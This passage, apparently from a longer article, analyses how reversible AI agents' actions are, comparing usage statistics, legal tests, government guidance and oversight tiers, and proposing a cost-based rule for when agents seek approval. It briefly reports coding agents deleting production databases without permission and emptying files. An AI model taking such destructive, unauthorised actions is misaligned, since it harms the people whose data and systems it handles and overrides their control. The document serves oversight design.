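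These percentages measure the importance of what people were working on, and the people usually took the final step themselves. If someone asks for help with a contract, Claude drafts a clause and the person decides whether to sign. The high-stakes tier also includes tasks with a major public, financial or legal impact even if they are reversible, so the 12% isn't a rate of irreversible tasks. For each question, Shao and colleagues compared the model's answers with human labels on ten conversations. They found 56% agreement and reworded the questions until the two agreed completely on the sampled conversations, which is weak evidence of how well the final questions work on new ones.

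| Source | What it counts | Share | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 998,481 tool calls through its public API | 0.8% | The action appears irreversible |
| Waghmare and Sufi, registry | 536 tools | 21.5% | The tool's most serious effect is irreversible |
| Waghmare and Sufi, replay | 8,761 calls in benchmark runs without an attack | 21.7% | The software would ask for approval |
| Shao and colleagues | Chatbot conversations with an actionable task | 12% | The task is irreversible or has a major impact |

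A low rate per call can still mean a high rate per task. At 0.8% per call, a task of 50 calls contains 0.4 irreversible actions on average. If these were spread at random, 33% of such tasks would contain at least one. The true share is likely to be lower, because irreversible actions probably cluster in certain tasks. An agent that sends one customer email, for example, may well send 30 more. Anthropic couldn't measure the share in its study because it had no reliable way to tell which API calls belonged to the same task.

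Anthropic doesn't seem to have updated its 0.8% figure. The outside researchers' project that produced the Claude.ai study excluded data from API customers. Other providers have published even less. Cursor, whose coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, reports that only "a small share" of agent actions need review by its automatic classifier. This is largely because many commands are on a permitted list or run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can affect. Actions that skip this review can still be irreversible.

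### Irreversible but harmless, reversible but harmful

The irreversible label doesn't record an action's cost, how long someone has to undo it, or whose consent they need. A lunch reminder and a $900 million wire transfer could each count as one irreversible action. Citibank's transfer of that size might not have counted, since the lenders could return the money and in the end had no right to keep it.

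Anthropic also had Claude score the risk of each call from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7, though the sender can't recall most emails. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, though a developer can often restore the previous version. Displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4. This may change nothing in the database, but if the wrong person sees a record, no one can undo the disclosure. The study doesn't report the average risk of the calls it labelled irreversible, so they could be more or less risky than the rest.

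The other 99.2% of calls aren't necessarily safe either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or exposed files. Writing to a file was the most common operation, at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaks of secrets at 17%. In some cases, an agent replaced working code with placeholders or emptied a file. A file edit looks routine in a log and is easy to reverse if someone kept the old version. But 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project the agent was working on, where programmers are less likely to keep earlier versions. Because the paper examined only reports of things going wrong, it can't show how often an ordinary edit does lasting damage.

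### Whether a person was involved

According to Anthropic, 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. In 73%, a person appeared to be involved in some way. The 73% figure is an upper bound, because when the researchers checked Claude's labels, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involvement, but sometimes labeled a person as involved when nobody was. For example, an agent that screens users' messages handles text written by people who aren't supervising it.

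So at least 27% of the calls had no apparent human involvement. If the irreversible calls were typical, about 2,200 of the 8,000 had none. But the study doesn't report human involvement separately for irreversible calls, and the published totals are consistent with any number from zero to all 8,000. People may watch more closely when an agent can email customers, but they were involved in only 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

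Human involvement doesn't guarantee careful review either. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asks the user before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests and that they stop paying close attention over time. Most requests probably deserve approval, so the 93% alone doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who has just approved dozens of harmless edits is less likely to notice a command that permanently deletes something.

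Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and doesn't require approving every action. That is reasonable for most code edits, because the user can stop the agent and restore the old version. But the user has to stop an email to a customer before it is sent, and the agent may give no warning if nobody has told it to ask first.

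## How law and official guidance decide whether harm can be undone

Anthropic's figure of 0.8% depends on how Claude interpreted "irreversible". Lawmakers, judges and government agencies have also had to decide what counts as irreversible, and their answers conflict. In an American court, for example, a right to recover money later usually means that a loss isn't irreparable. But the European Commission must disregard claims for damages when it judges how risky a use of AI is.

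### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Many of these are listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring and education. Under *Article 7*, the Commission can add a use in one of these areas if its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. One of the article's eleven criteria for judging this risk is how far the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical solutions available to correct it.

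A technical solution could be a saved copy of the data, or a delay like Railway's 48 hours before erasure. The same mistake can therefore become more reversible as tools improve. But the article doesn't specify who must control the solution. Railway could restore PocketOS's database all along, but Crane didn't know that. If a copy held by a supplier counts as available, his loss was easy to reverse.

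Under this criterion, an outcome that adversely affects health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, whatever tools exist to correct it. If a hiring system rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity, the employer can change "rejected" to "shortlisted" in a second, but the Commission can't treat the outcome as easily reversible because the system has already discriminated against her.

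This limit excludes most of what the criterion would otherwise cover. The Commission uses the criterion to judge the risk of harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the limit applies to any outcome that includes such harm. On this reading, the criterion mostly covers mistakes that someone corrects before they hurt anybody, such as a wrongful rejection that a recruiter notices before it affects the applicant's chances. For these mistakes, how quickly someone notices the error matters more than the cost of repairing it.

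The Commission must also consider how far existing EU law provides effective redress, excluding claims for damages, so the applicant's right to sue for compensation doesn't make the hiring system look safer. Two further criteria are whether people can reasonably opt out of the outcome and whether they are in a weak position compared with the organisation using the system. These criteria focus on the people who would live with a mistake, who often aren't the ones who chose to use AI.

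The wording is still current. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lists no changes to Articles 7 to 9. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027.

The test in Article 7 applies to whole categories of use, such as software that ranks job applicants, so a company can't use it to decide whether its agent may send a particular email. American judges, by contrast, decide whether the remedy for a particular harm can wait.

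### Irreparable harm in American courts

A lawsuit can take years, and the defendant may do damage before it ends. A plaintiff can ask for a *preliminary injunction*, an order that restrains the defendant until the court decides the case. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008) requires the plaintiff to show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. The second requirement is an established test for harm done before a case is decided.

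In *Winter*, environmental groups sought to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, saying it injured whales and dolphins. The Navy's own assessment predicted 564 physical injuries and about 170,000 temporary disturbances, but the Navy said nobody had documented an injury in 40 years of training there. The groups answered that beaked whales dive deep and spend little time at the surface, so people might not see the injured ones. A lack of recorded harm is weak evidence that no harm occurred if nobody could have noticed it, and this applies to an agent's logs as well.

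The lower courts had held that a *possibility* of irreparable harm could be enough where the plaintiff had a strong case. The Supreme Court called this too lenient and required that the harm be likely. But it decided the case mainly by weighing the competing interests. The majority thought the need to train sailors to find enemy submarines plainly outweighed any irreparable injury to the whales. They also pointed out that delay could do lasting damage, since it might be too late by the time the Navy had proved that it couldn't train enough forces.

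A preliminary injunction requires irreparable harm, but irreparable harm alone is not enough. Most rules for agents are simpler and require approval for an irreversible action, however much the principal would gain from acting at once.

### When money repairs the harm

A loss of money usually fails the test, because a court can order repayment later. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), a federal agency was dismissing Jeanne Murray, a probationary analyst, and she asked to keep her job while she appealed. The U.S. Supreme Court refused, because a statute entitled her to back pay if she won. It held that a temporary loss of income that the employee will eventually recover isn't usually irreparable, and it quoted an earlier ruling that "money, time and energy" spent in the meantime are not enough.

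Reversal cost and interim harm thus count for very little if compensation will come later. The Court said that an employee with no savings, or one who can't quickly find other work, doesn't meet the test "however severely" this affects her, though it left room for truly extraordinary cases. The majority also expected a successful appeal to repair any damage to Murray's reputation, leaving no residue. Justice William Douglas disagreed. He thought a dismissal could leave residue for life, because people who hear the accusation often never hear that the employee was cleared.

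A loss of money can be irreparable when the party who loses it has no realistic way to get it back. In the August 2025 case *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, the government asked the U.S. Supreme Court for a *stay*, which would suspend a lower court's order to keep paying research grants while the government appealed. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets US Cut Millions in NIH Grants* reports that the government put the grants at issue at $783 million, a figure the researchers' side called made up. Courts also consider irreparable harm when deciding whether to grant a stay.

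The Court sided with the government and gave two reasons for thinking it wouldn't get the grant money back. The recipients hadn't said they would repay the grants if they lost, and they had argued that they couldn't continue their research without federal funds, which suggested that they couldn't afford to repay. Both reasons concern whether a third party is willing and able to reverse a payment, which also decided how much of its money Citibank recovered quickly. Citibank had one advantage over the government, because a judge could freeze its money in the lenders' accounts, whereas researchers spend grants on salaries and equipment.

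Each side claimed that its own loss was irreparable. According to SCOTUSblog, the suing states described an "unrecoverable loss of scientific knowledge", and the private plaintiffs added that they had no money of their own to fill the gap. Their lack of money made the interruption worse for them, but it also helped the government by making repayment less likely. Murray's possible lack of savings didn't help her either, and in both cases the side with fewer reserves had to bear the interim harm.

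### Singapore's framework for agents

Unlike the EU's criteria and the American test, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) was written with AI agents in mind. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, published this guidance for organisations in January and revised it in May.

IMDA's guidance includes reversibility among the factors that determine how much damage an agent could do. If an agent can change data or systems, the organisation should consider whether people can easily reverse those changes. IMDA warns that changes may not be easy to reverse if they trigger further obligations, as a contract or a sale does. It gives scheduling meetings as an example of an easily reversible action, since the agent can reschedule them, and emailing people outside the organisation as an example of one that is hard to reverse.

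IMDA also recommends human approval before certain actions, including irreversible ones. Its examples are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. This turns "easily reversed" in the risk assessment into a rough yes-or-no category. A payment that a regular supplier will probably return when asked is on the same list as a deletion that nobody can undo.

Elsewhere the framework is more flexible about payments. It describes a setup where an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount, and suggests letting users set their own purchase limits. Such limits take account of the size of a payment but not the cost of getting it back. A €5,000 hotel booking with free cancellation could need approval while a non-refundable €400 ticket didn't.

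IMDA doesn't define grades of reversibility, but the May version includes a case study of a company that uses them. Dayos, which automates office work, gave an agent its internal IT requests after scoring each type of request for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically check each step.

| Tier at Dayos | Share of requests | Reversibility | Examples | What the agent may do |
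|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Full | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms; engineers audit a selection every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Partial | Updating the list of accounts, correcting links between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Limited | Releasing software, changing permissions | Nothing |

According to the case study, people can correct any error in the first tier "without any lasting damage" because every action there is reversible, but this is doubtful for access requests. Suppose the agent mistakenly gives an employee access to a folder of salaries. The employee is the user who confirms the action, and has little reason to object. The error could go unnoticed for two weeks, or for good if the audit doesn't happen to include it. An engineer can withdraw the access in seconds, but the employee will still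 know any salaries they have read. Dayos's grades describe how completely someone can change a setting back, and don't account for what happens in the meantime.

### Amazon's three tiers

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises companies that build agents on its services to use three tiers of human oversight (*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*). An agent may take low-risk, reversible actions alone. It may take medium-risk actions if it tells an operator. Actions that are either high-risk or irreversible need a person's explicit approval.

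Reversibility isn't graded here either. It appears in the definitions of the lowest and highest tiers, but only risk defines the middle one. An order with a 10% cancellation fee could fit any of the three, depending on whether the company thinks the fee makes the order irreversible. Because of the word "or", every irreversible action, including an emailed lunch invitation, needs approval regardless of risk.

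AWS says each request to a reviewer should include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and a history of the agent's actions so far. The list doesn't include how to undo the action, how long that will remain possible or whose consent it would take. The impact assessment could cover these points, but a company could follow the list literally and leave them out.

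The two sets of guidance differ slightly on what to do when no reviewer answers. IMDA suggests refusing the action by default. AWS suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or using a "safe default" that the company defines. Refusal is safe if waiting does little harm. But if the security agent suspects a stolen password at 2 a.m., refusing to lock the account leaves any thief with access, and a second reviewer who is awake would be more useful than either default.

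### One missed salary under four tests

Suppose an AI agent in a personnel department wrongly records that an employee has left, and the company doesn't pay her €3,000 salary. She complains, and after a month the company corrects the record and pays her in full. By then she has borrowed money for rent.

An American court would probably find no irreparable harm, because her employer can pay what it owes. Under AWS's tiers, the company could class the change as low-risk and reversible, since a clerk can correct the record in minutes, and let the agent make it alone. IMDA asks whether changes are easily reversed, and the company would reach the same answer unless it considered the pay that depends on the record. Article 7 doesn't apply to single actions, but by its reasoning the answer would depend on how the month affected her. If she went without medicine, the outcome harmed her health, and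 the later payment wouldn't make it easily reversible.

| Test | What counts as undone | Who bears the interim harm | Cost of undoing | Time | Third-party consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An easy correction, unless the outcome harmed health, safety or rights | People affected by the system; the criteria give them weight | "Easily", with no figure | No limit stated | Not mentioned |
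| US courts | Later payment or another adequate remedy | The party who loses the request for an order | Usually doesn't count | Harm before the final decision | Matters if a recipient won't or can't repay |
| IMDA | A change that people can easily reverse | Not specified | "Easily", with optional limits on payment size | No undo window | Implied by the warning about contracts and sales |
| AWS | Not defined | Not specified | Not mentioned | Only a time limit for reviewers | Not mentioned |

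None of the four sets an amount of money or a number of hours beyond which an action becomes irreversible. The American test comes closest to covering third-party consent, but only because judges look at the facts of each case, which an agent's principal can't do before every tool call.

### A simple line or degrees

The best argument for a simple rule is that it is hard to argue around. The person estimating how reversible an action is will often want the agent to ask for permission less often. That person can assume that a colleague will notice any mistake within the hour, that the fee will be small and that the bank will help, without any single assumption looking unreasonable. Under Article 7, such an estimate isn't relevant to a discriminatory rejection, so a company can't argue that the rejection is harmless because correcting it takes one click.

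A line is also more predictable and takes less information to apply. Waghmare and Sufi's review gives this some support, because agreement was weakest at the middle levels and a rule that depends on those levels will produce disputes.

But a legal line is hard to apply predictably when the words that define it are vague. In *Sampson*, the appeals court thought that lost earnings or a damaged reputation might be "irreparable", and the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. By 2025, whether harm involving grant money was irreparable depended on the recipients' finances. "Fundamental rights" is also broad and includes the protection of personal data, so lawyers could argue about which everyday mistakes fall under it.

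In her dissent in *Winter*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg defended the "sliding scale" that courts had long used, under which a plaintiff with a very strong case could get an order by showing a lower likelihood of harm. Her scale concerned probabilities, not how hard the harm would be to repair, but similar reasoning applies to agents. A rule based only on reversibility would treat an agent that gets one refund in ten wrong the same as one that gets one in 10,000 wrong. The first agent's principal should want approval even for refunds that are fairly easy to reverse, while the second's can tolerate refunds that are harder to reverse.

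A strict line can also weaken the checks it is meant to guarantee, because it adds to the approval fatigue that Anthropic saw among users of Claude Code. IMDA warns of the same problem and suggests watching for reviewers who almost never refuse. Grading actions by how reversible they are would let most harmless emails go out without review and leave the reviewer more attention for a large payment.

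The two arguments are strongest for different kinds of harm. A principal that underestimates its own financial losses will bear them, so it has a reason to estimate better next time. If the harm falls on a job applicant or a patient, the principal may never be affected, so a fixed line that doesn't depend on estimates makes more sense. Article 7 already takes this approach by treating reversibility as a matter of degree, except for harm to health, safety and fundamental rights.

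Applying the same division to agents would still require someone to foresee which kind of harm an action could cause, and one action can cause both. Losing the database mostly meant lost money and extra work for PocketOS, but a rental customer who needed the car to get to a hospital appointment that Saturday could have suffered harm that money can't repair.

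## Building action tiers from cost, time and consent

The tests in law and official guidance don't specify thresholds, so a principal that wants graded rules for its agents has to choose its own figures. The formula below illustrates one way to combine them. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has tested it on working agents.

### The burden of a mistake

The *burden* of a mistake, B, is the average loss when an agent takes a particular action wrongly:

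B = C + H + qR + (1 − q)L

- C is the reversal cost, which the principal pays whether or not the attempt succeeds.
- H is the interim harm.
- q is the chance that the reversal succeeds.
- R is the residue after a successful reversal, in dollars as far as anyone can price it.
- L is the lasting loss if the reversal fails.

R and L exclude any harm already in H, since the formula would otherwise count it twice.

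Time affects H, which grows with the detection delay and the time to restore. Third-party cooperation affects both q and H, because an outsider may refuse to help or take days to answer.

### When to ask first

Approval prevents a loss only if the action is a mistake and the reviewer catches it. The agent should therefore ask first if

p × d × B > cost of asking,

where p is the chance that the action is a mistake and d is the chance that a reviewer catches a mistake. The cost of asking includes the reviewer's time and whatever the principal loses by waiting, which is the price of keeping the option value of a later decision.

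*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) traces the idea to Eric Horvitz, who argued in 1999 that software should use decision theory to choose when to act and when to involve the user.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a robot that has failed at a task. The robot can either make the repair that fits its own diagnosis or ask a person one question first. A repair costs 1 unit, a wrong repair costs 10 more, and asking costs 3. The person gives a correct answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the expected cost is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy, the expected costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. If asking costs 10, the robot should never ask, however poor its diagnosis.

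The person's wrong answers can turn a correct repair into a wrong one. Reviewers of agents can do similar damage by refusing correct actions. If they refuse one correct action in 100, each worth $50 to the principal, this adds about $0.50 to the cost of asking.

### Four invented cases

Suppose that an agent gets 0.5% of its actions wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of mistakes, and asking costs $2. Asking is then worthwhile if B is above

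$2 ÷ (0.005 × 0.8) = $500.

| Mistaken action | C | H | q | R | L | B | Saving from asking | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking that the principal can cancel for a fee | $50 | $0 | 1 | $0 | n/a | $50 | $0.20 | No |
| $10,000 transfer to the wrong account | $100 | $200 | 0.6 | $0 | $10,000 | $4,300 | $17.20 | Yes |
| Deletion that only the host can restore | $500 | $12,000 | 0.9 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $23,400 | $93.60 | Yes |
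| The same deletion with self-service undo | $5 | $100 | 1 | $0 | n/a | $105 | $0.42 | No |

Both deletions do $400 of harm an hour. The host takes 30 hours to restore the data, while with self-service undo someone notices the mistake and reverses it within 15 minutes. For the deletion that only the host can restore, the burden is

$500 + $12,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100,000 = $23,400,

more than 200 times the burden with self-service undo, though the agent sends the same command.

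With the other figures unchanged, the same two actions need approval at any error rate from about 0.06% to 2.4%, so a rough estimate of the error rate is enough. The estimates of B matter more, because they can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

A more common rule doesn't involve this calculation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends involving a person if the agent's chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost is over budget. Its examples of irreversible actions are sending emails, deleting files and making purchases. Read literally, the rule requires approval for the booking and both deletions, and probably for the transfer too. Approval for the booking would cost the principal $2 and save 20 cents.

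### What the average hides

A rare, very large loss can have little effect on the burden, B. Suppose reversal fails after one mistake in 200 and each failure costs $60,000. This adds only $300 to B, so the agent may still be allowed to act alone. But an agent that takes 200 such actions a day makes one mistake a day, and will cause a $60,000 loss about once every 200 working days. A small company may not survive that loss, though a large one can treat it as an ordinary expense.

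The principal therefore also needs a cap on the worst loss. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, limits an agent to authorised actions that keep the risk of severe harm within a bound, and only then compares averages. A firm might require approval for any action with more than a one in 100,000 chance of losing over $50,000. The action with a one in 40,000 chance of losing $60,000 would then need approval despite its low average loss.

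The average can also hide an undo window that closes too early. The $105 burden assumes that someone always notices the deletion in time. Suppose instead that the window is 48 hours, as at Railway, and that one mistaken deletion in 250 goes unnoticed for longer, after which the $100,000 of data is gone. The average burden rises to

0.996 × $105 + 0.004 × $100,000 = $505,

which is just enough to require approval. The share of mistakes that someone notices before the window closes is therefore more useful than the average detection delay.

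Consent needs a separate flag because a single q can mix a promise with a guess. The 0.6 for the transfer is a guess about how a stranger will respond. Tang and colleagues separate guesses about what people might permit from a record of what they have permitted, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified event, such as someone giving or withdrawing consent, can change that record. A principal could similarly record whether undoing an action needs nobody else, someone who has already agreed, or someone who hasn't. In the last case, the principal could set q to zero when deciding whether the agent may act alone. The burden then rises to $10,300 for the transfer and to $112,500 for the deletion that only the host can restore.

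One customer's estimate also assumes that other customers don't need help at the same time. Suppose a model update causes 20 companies' agents to delete their databases on the same morning, and the host has one engineer, who takes half an hour to restore each database. The last customer waits nine and a half hours longer than the first, which adds $3,800 of interim harm at $400 an hour.

Wang and colleagues modelled several agents that share one reviewer's attention, so each question can delay the others. They show that ranking the questions by looking at each agent separately isn't optimal. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules for when to ask.

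The cost of asking therefore changes with the reviewer's workload. If it rises from $2 to $20, the line moves from $500 to $5,000, and the agent may make the $10,000 transfer without approval. Wang and colleagues mention that when staff are short, OpenTable, a restaurant booking company, can already adjust the thresholds at which its customer service agents involve a person. That may be sensible for bookings, but a company shouldn't drop the check on large payments because its reviewers are busy.

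Finally, B adds up everyone's losses without showing who bears them. Most of the $400 an hour might fall on the principal's customers, who chose neither the agent nor its permissions. The principal could estimate the customers' share separately and offer them a contract that promises compensation. The principal's own reviewer has no authority to accept a loss on a customer's behalf, so the reviewer's approval can't replace the customer's consent. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights still needs a fixed rule, whatever the formula gives.

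### Turning the results into tiers

With the cap and the consent flag, the four cases fall into four tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | Asking costs more than it saves, any severe loss is within the cap, and undoing the action needs no new consent | The booking |
| Act and notify | The same conditions hold, but only if someone learns of the action before the undo window closes | The deletion with self-service undo |
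| Ask first | Asking saves more than it costs, or undoing the action needs consent that nobody has given | The transfer |
| Never act alone | The chance of a severe loss is over the cap, or the action could seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights | The deletion that only the host can restore |

In the strictest tier, the agent may prepare the action, but a person checks it and carries it out. The deletion that only the host can restore belongs there because it has a one in 2,000 chance of causing a $100,000 loss.

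Approval doesn't remove all the risk. If the reviewer misses a fifth of mistakes, that deletion still has an expected loss of 0.005 × 0.2 × $23,400, or $23.40, each time someone approves it. If the deletion is worth less than that to the principal, nobody should carry it out.

*CATWAY* (2026), a scheme for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, lets a robot refuse an instruction as well as act on it or ask about it. In its example, the penalty for asking about a clear instruction is 1 unit higher than for carrying it out, while the penalty for carrying out an unsafe one is 18 units higher than for asking about it. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should not carry it out without asking once the chance that it is unsafe reaches one in 19, or about 5%.

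### Finding the numbers

A principal can measure most of the inputs, though some only roughly.

| Input | How to measure it | What to assume if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake, p | Check a random sample of the agent's past actions | The highest rate consistent with the sample |
| Chance that a reviewer catches it, d | Put known mistakes in the review queue and count how many reviewers catch | 1 when deciding whether to ask; 0 when deciding whether approval makes the action safe |
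| Reversal cost, C | Read fee schedules and supplier contracts; time the staff during a restore drill | The highest fee in the contract, plus a day's work |
| Interim harm, H | Multiply the hourly loss by the delays in incident records and drills | Nobody notices until the next scheduled check |
| Chance of reversal, q | Count successful drills, and past recalls of payments or messages | 0 |
| Residue, R | Compare the data before and after a drill | The cost of checking every record by hand |
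| Lasting loss, L | Use the amount sent, or the cost of replacing what is gone | Over the cap |
| Cost of asking | Record reviewers' time and how long agents wait | The reviewer's time alone |

Restore drills, or practice recoveries on a test copy, reveal much less about rare failures than about cost and time. A company whose last 20 drills all succeeded could still have a 14% failure rate, because even at that rate it would have about a 5% chance of 20 successes in a row. With $100,000 at stake, this uncertainty alone could add up to $14,000 to the burden. To show with similar confidence that failures add less than $500, the company would need about 600 successes in a row. AWS advises companies to test their rollback procedures every quarter. At that rate, 600 drills would take 150 years, while automated daily drills would take less than two years.

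For payments, the company's bank can report how many recalls it requested and how much money came back. These records should separate payments to regular suppliers from payments to strangers. The FBI's 58% figure is a poor substitute because it measures the share of money frozen in selected fraud cases.

Incident records usually understate detection delay because they leave out mistakes nobody has noticed yet. An audit of a few hundred old actions would find some of these mistakes and could help estimate the error rate, though small samples give wide ranges. For example, ten mistakes in 2,000 actions suggest a rate between about 0.2% and 0.9%. That uncertainty wouldn't change which of the four invented actions need approval.

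The chance that a reviewer catches a mistake also depends on how many actions the rule sends for approval. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person leads to "rubber-stamp approvals". If extra requests for trivial bookings cut the catch rate from 80% to 40%, the host-only deletion's expected loss after review triples from $23.40 to $70.20.

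Two estimates of the same input may also differ, as Sufi's ratings often differed from the registry's draft labels. If the assumptions are written down, the principal can at least see why.

### Making actions easier to undo

A principal can often reduce the burden of an action instead of adding a reviewer. Self-service undo cuts the burden of the deletion from $23,400 to $105. At a 0.5% error rate, that saves about $116 per deletion, while approval saves less than $94 and takes up a reviewer's time. If keeping the deleted data for another 48 hours costs less than about $20, soft deletion is the better choice, provided that people notice mistakes within that window.

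Delayed sending works similarly. Suppose the firm holds each transfer for four hours while software compares it with the firm's invoices, and cancelling a held transfer costs $5. If the software catches 89% of mistakes, the average burden falls from $4,300 to about $477, below the $500 line. If it catches 85%, the average burden is $649, above the line. The hold also delays every correct payment by four hours.

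Saving the earlier state helps when the action changes data that the principal controls. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin's database without permission. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), Replit reversed the mistake using saved checkpoints. But a saved copy lowers the tier only for the data it contains. Waghmare and Sufi don't let a saved file justify a lower level for a payment, a disclosure or an automatic process that the edit triggers. They also require the audit record to identify the copy so someone can find it later.

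Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works they coded had any rollback mechanism. They recommend linking each outside effect to the records that justified it, so that if an address in the agent's memory turns out to be wrong, someone can list every parcel the agent sent there.

An undo may also need its own permission. Tallam proposes that permission to take an action should include permission to compensate for it, while *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, treats compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. Tallam's approach avoids waiting for approval while harm builds up. Separate authorisation is safer when the undo could erase someone else's later work, and Tallam acknowledges that compensation is hard when several agents act at once. A principal could authorise an undo in advance on condition that nothing has changed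 since the action, and require approval otherwise.

### Holding back a whole task

*Staging* means preparing an agent's actions but delaying their effects until the whole task has been checked. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built *Cordon*, software that does this. The agent's file changes go into a separate copy of its workspace, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. Messages and other outside actions wait in an *effect outbox*. Cordon records which results the agent used to produce each change or message. At the end of the task, it checks these connections and the agent's permissions, then either applies the changes and releases the messages or discards them all.

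This can reveal problems that are not visible in any single step. In one example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log, and drafts a message to colleagues. Reading logs and sending updates are routine, but together they may disclose the key. Cordon can block the message because it records that the summary came from the log. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a similar rule, under which a task's effects are kept only if the whole task meets its conditions.

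Chen and colleagues tested 45 tasks, each with a risky combination of steps. An ordinary agent carried out the risky effect in all 45. Versions of existing defences prevented it in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. The researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the results are good evidence that the mechanism works, but they don't show how often it would prevent harm in ordinary use. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

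In a test that automatically approved every request, 45 tasks led to 45 approvals. The average task took 31.4 seconds with Cordon and 25.6 seconds without it. A person in a meeting would take much longer to answer each request.

Cordon also discarded file changes reliably, leaving no unwanted differences in 15 trials. Discarding the changes took a median of about four milliseconds. Git's ordinary commands for restoring files left a median of 73 differences, largely because they left in place files the agent had created. Adding a command that removes such files let the task resume in 12 of the 15 trials, but it didn't restore file permissions the agent had changed.

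These results apply only while Cordon controls the effect. Once it releases an email, it can keep a record for compensation but can't withdraw the message. It also can't guarantee an undo for plugins whose effects it can't observe. Staging doesn't suit a step whose result the agent needs next. For example, an agent that needs a hotel's confirmation number to arrange an airport transfer can't leave the hotel booking in an outbox until the end.

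### A scale for buried nuclear waste

Nuclear agencies have had an official scale of reversibility for 15 years, covering the retrieval of radioactive waste from deep underground. It came out of a project with participants from 15 countries. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012) calls retrievability "a matter of degree", since people could still recover the waste in the distant future with enough money and effort. The six stages below come from the agency's leaflet *Compréhension internationale des notions de réversibilité des décisions et récupérabilité des déchets* (2011).

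| Stage | Where the waste is | What retrieval takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In storage at the surface | Ordinary handling, which the store's design allows for |
| 2 | In an underground disposal cell | Putting the packages in, done in reverse |
| 3 | In a sealed cell | Preparatory work underground |
| 4 | In a sealed zone | Digging out the access tunnels again |
| 5 | In a closed repository | Digging new access from the surface |
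| 6 | In packages that have decayed over a very long time | Mining |

The scale ranks effort and shows costs rising from stage to stage, but doesn't give amounts. It also doesn't measure interim harm or the chance that retrieval fails. In these respects it is closer to Waghmare and Sufi's levels than to the burden formula. The agency designed it to help experts talk with the public, not to decide who may bury or retrieve anything.

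The nuclear approach handles time better than most rules for agents. The same waste package moves through the stages, and many of the moves follow a decision, such as whether to seal a tunnel, when people can reconsider. An agent's undo window usually closes without anyone making a decision. A host could copy the nuclear approach by asking the customer to confirm before a soft deletion becomes permanent.

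Making retrieval easier can also reduce safety. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2011) warns that keeping a waste repository open for longer adds running costs and radiation exposure, and increases the risk that someone abandons it unsealed. Some Swedish groups want retrieval to be as easy as possible so that future generations can choose, while others want it to be difficult so that those generations are less likely to come into contact with the waste. Soft deletion poses a similar but smaller problem because medical records that a clinic meant to erase can still leak during the 48 hours.

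The nuclear industry also runs something like restore drills. Andra, the French waste agency, built a test tunnel at the surface to see whether a robot could pull out packages of high-level waste after long burial. *Retrieval of High Level Waste for the Cigéo Project* (Bosgiraud, Dumont and colleagues, 2016) describes how engineers heated the steel lining to as much as 90°C and sprayed it with salt water. They had to replace the robot's cameras twice because of the heat. The robot could still pull the packages, but it scraped up flakes of rust that collected at the tunnel entrance and could have jammed the radiation door. Andra decided to develop a second robot to brush and vacuum up the rust. It also plans to retrieve a few real packages at regular intervals once the repository is in use, whether or not anyone has decided to take the waste out.
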